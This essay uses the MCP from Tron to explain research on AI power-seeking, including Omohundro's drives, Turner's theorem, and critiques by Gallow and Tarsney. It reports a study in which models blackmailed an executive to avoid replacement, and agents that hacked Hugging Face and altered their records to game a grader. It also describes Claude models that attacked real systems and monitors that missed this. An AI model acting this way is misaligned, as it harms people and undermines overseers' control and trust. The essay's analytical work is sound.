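Omohundro derived all this from a robot's goal of playing chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. More computing power and energy would help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone to get them. It would also protect its goal, because it would play less chess if somebody reprogrammed it to prefer checkers. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, adds that such systems would spread their data over several locations and learn to detect deception.

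The same reasoning applies to many goals besides chess. Bostrom, the philosopher behind the paperclip maximizer, gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the idea that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

The MCP does much of what Omohundro predicted. It improves itself by absorbing other programs, raids outside computers and tries to stop Bradley from finishing Tron, the program that would monitor it. But Omohundro's robot does these things to play chess, whereas the MCP seems to have lost interest in chess, and the only games it still cares about are the ones in which prisoners fight. Dillinger's complaint that it wants too much suggests that acquiring things has become an end in itself. If so, the raids serve no further goal, and the MCP's hostility to Tron is a better example of an instrumental goal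 because it protects the raids.

The film also never shows how the MCP, which began as a chess program, learned to predict the effects of its actions on the outside world. An ordinary chess program compares positions on a board, which contain no power switch or bank account. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, argued against Omohundro that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the game. That is true of the chess programs people could buy in 1982. Omohundro, however, was describing a system that can predict how its actions will affect the world, including its own future.

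### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues gave a mathematical proof of a result related to Omohundro's verbal argument. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with some reward, and asked what the best strategy would usually look like if nobody knew the rewards in advance.

Suppose an agent can go left to state A, or go right and choose among states B, C and D. It stays in whichever state it reaches, and only that state's reward counts. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. Going left is better only if A has the highest reward, so going right is better with probability 3/4.

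The result doesn't depend on a particular reward distribution. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to A in six of them and to B, C or D in the other 18. Turner and colleagues' proof also rearranges rewards among states. Under certain conditions, if one choice offers a copy of everything another offers, at least as many arrangements favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

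They defined the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward the agent could get from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is 1/2 for an agent stuck in A and 3/4 for one that can still choose among B, C and D. The agent that goes right therefore has more power, and it doesn't need to enjoy power or even have a concept of it.

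If A is the state in which the agent is switched off, the example becomes an argument about shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with Pac-Man. They kept the game's rules but imagined replacing the score with many other rewards. Staying alive still tends to be the better strategy, because a dead player can reach only the final screen, while a living one can reach thousands of other situations.

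The theorem is harder to apply to trained systems because it covers the best possible strategies in finite environments, and trained systems rarely find the best strategy in anything complicated. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over, but didn't prove it. Engineers also don't draw rewards at random. A company that wants its software to stop when told to will try to make stopping the most rewarding outcome, although it may not succeed.

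The theorem also doesn't address whether an agent gains power at other people's expense. An agent could keep its options open without taking anything from anyone, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others. In *Tron*, the MCP gains control by locking employees out of their own work.

### Useful things that nobody pursues

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks that much of the argument for instrumental convergence conflates two claims. Power may be useful for most goals, but it doesn't follow that an agent with one of those goals will seek it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow used himself as an example. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. A robot whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon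 as possible has no reason to stop and hoard resources, since that would delay the delivery.

Gallow then supposed that a superintelligent agent's desires are random and asked which choices they would favour. He found that the agent would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, keep its present desires intact, and allow it more choices later. The last tendency is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. But Gallow denied that it amounts to seeking power in the ordinary sense, and he found no general tendency towards survival or collecting resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the fear that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

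*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes the same objection further, arguing that agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that AI systems would pursue power so strongly that they would disempower humanity to get it.

Even the idea that a rational agent protects its goals is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper that Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. The film is of little help on this question because it never shows when or why the MCP gave up chess.

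Another philosopher, Tarsney (2025), partly defended instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He compared situations by the range of outcomes an agent could bring about in each, including gambles between outcomes. An agent with random goals is more than 50% likely to choose a situation that offers everything another does and something extra. If that situation widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

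Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. Tarsney admitted that his first results were elementary, but pointed out that they imply an agent which gains in every direction from more power will take a risk to get it if the risk is small enough. This partly answers Gallow, because taking a risk for something is a way of pursuing it.

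Tarsney conceded that real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others. In many cases, nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, so instrumental convergence predicts nothing. He expected it to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because gaining that much power would close off few possibilities.

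For most of the film, trying to gain power is risky for the MCP. A raid on the Pentagon might bring it more information, or it might bring investigators to ENCOM, and whether the risk is worth taking depends on goals that the MCP never explains. Tarsney's argument would apply much better if the MCP could really control both the Pentagon and the Kremlin.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The scene in which the MCP threatens Dillinger has a close counterpart in AI research. In June 2025, Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study that placed language models in fictional companies and gave them the chance to do harm. In one scenario, the model finds out that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude, Anthropic's model, threatened to tell his wife and superiors about the affair.

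*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's study found at least some willingness to do harm in models from every major provider it tested, not just Claude, when they had enough autonomy and something stood in the way of their goals. Besides blackmail, the harm included corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to strategic reasoning rather than confusion.

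The researchers had supplied both the threat of replacement and the secret, so the study can't show how often a model would face both at a real company. Anthropic knew of no real-world case at the time. The blackmail scenario also involved an imminent action. A model that gathered secrets about people for years in case they became a threat would be more like the MCP, and Anthropic mentioned something similar only as a possibility.

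Both threats depend on a secret that an executive wants to hide. They differ mainly in what the software stands to lose. Claude made its threat to avoid being replaced. Dillinger objects to the MCP's plans for the Pentagon but isn't trying to replace it, and the MCP threatens him so that it can keep expanding. Both cases count as power-seeking, but the experiment is evidence only for threats made to avoid replacement.

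The secrets also differ, since the executive's affair has nothing to do with the model, while the MCP owes its protection to the theft it threatens to expose.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, software agents entered other organisations' computers without permission, as the MCP does. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another. Around 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

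The agents appear to have been trying to get a passing grade. The test's developers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible, and agents stuck on one looked for a way to cheat. They believed an automated grader would check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check.

The attack was power-seeking, and some of the agents recognised that it was out of bounds. But they had no grievance against Hugging Face and no plan to put themselves in charge of anything. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions, as something like the MCP might, but mostly to fool the grader. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

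These conclusions are somewhat uncertain because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. Although the motive sounded harmless, one of the investigators still called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Anthropic described four other incidents in September 2026. Its Claude models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

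Anthropic found that the models pursued the exercise recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept asserting that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it wasn't. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thought its stopping might have been luck.

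Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four cases, no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between agents. But Mythos 5 looked for money at one point, because it needed to pay for a phone number to register an email address. This is a small, real example of the behavior Omohundro predicted, in which a system with a narrow task tries to get a resource that would be useful for almost any task.

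In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

### Where the resemblance breaks down

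The film accurately portrays several things that matter in this research. The MCP starts with legitimate access and extends it, has particular reason to fear an independent monitor, and uses people as well as machines to get what it wants.

The MCP is much less helpful as a guide to what a warning would look like. It tells Dillinger about its plans for the Pentagon a week in advance. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI wasn't aware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The agents did write down their reasoning, but it contained a great deal about grading rather than ambitions like the MCP's.

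A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. Anthropic tested monitors that read what a model writes as it works, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's claims about a simulation. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had also trusted those claims too much at first. In *Tron*, the script usually has the MCP say truthfully what it wants, so viewers can believe it.

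The single central machine is another simplification. Tron frees every program by destroying one core. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents shared the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, but many others passed tasks on, and some risked failing their own test to get information for the rest. Stopping any one agent would probably not have ended the attack. Still, they all ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the old image of a company with a dangerous machine on its premises still partly fits.

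The MCP's personality may be the most misleading part of the character. It is bored, vain and contemptuous of people, so a viewer could easily conclude that software without such feelings would be safe. The agent in Turner and colleagues' theorem has no feelings, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need contempt for people to do so. Someone who knows that software doesn't get bored may make the opposite mistake and dismiss concern about power-seeking software as a confusion of machines with people.

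Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, objected to using films in this discussion at all. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out that a storyteller has to choose one version of events and fill it with detail, while a forecaster should assign probabilities to many. *Tron* has a chess program, a crooked executive, a laser and a plan to enter the Pentagon, and each detail makes the story more vivid but the whole combination less likely. Yudkowsky also noticed that people who would never call *The Terminator* a prophecy still cite it as though it were a historical case.

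He thought that even asking whether the future will resemble a particular film does harm, because the question draws attention to who will win a fight and away from other ways an AI might be built. This is a strong objection to using the MCP as evidence about real software. It is a weaker objection to using the character to illustrate an argument that doesn't depend on it, such as Omohundro's, as long as nobody counts the resemblance as further support.

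Fiction may also affect AI systems more directly. Language models learn from text that includes stories about hostile computers, and a model given a scenario in which an executive has a secret and plans to replace it might continue the plot as those stories do. This would explain the threat in Anthropic's experiment about as well as instrumental reasoning does. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train otherwise similar models with and without such stories and give them the same test.
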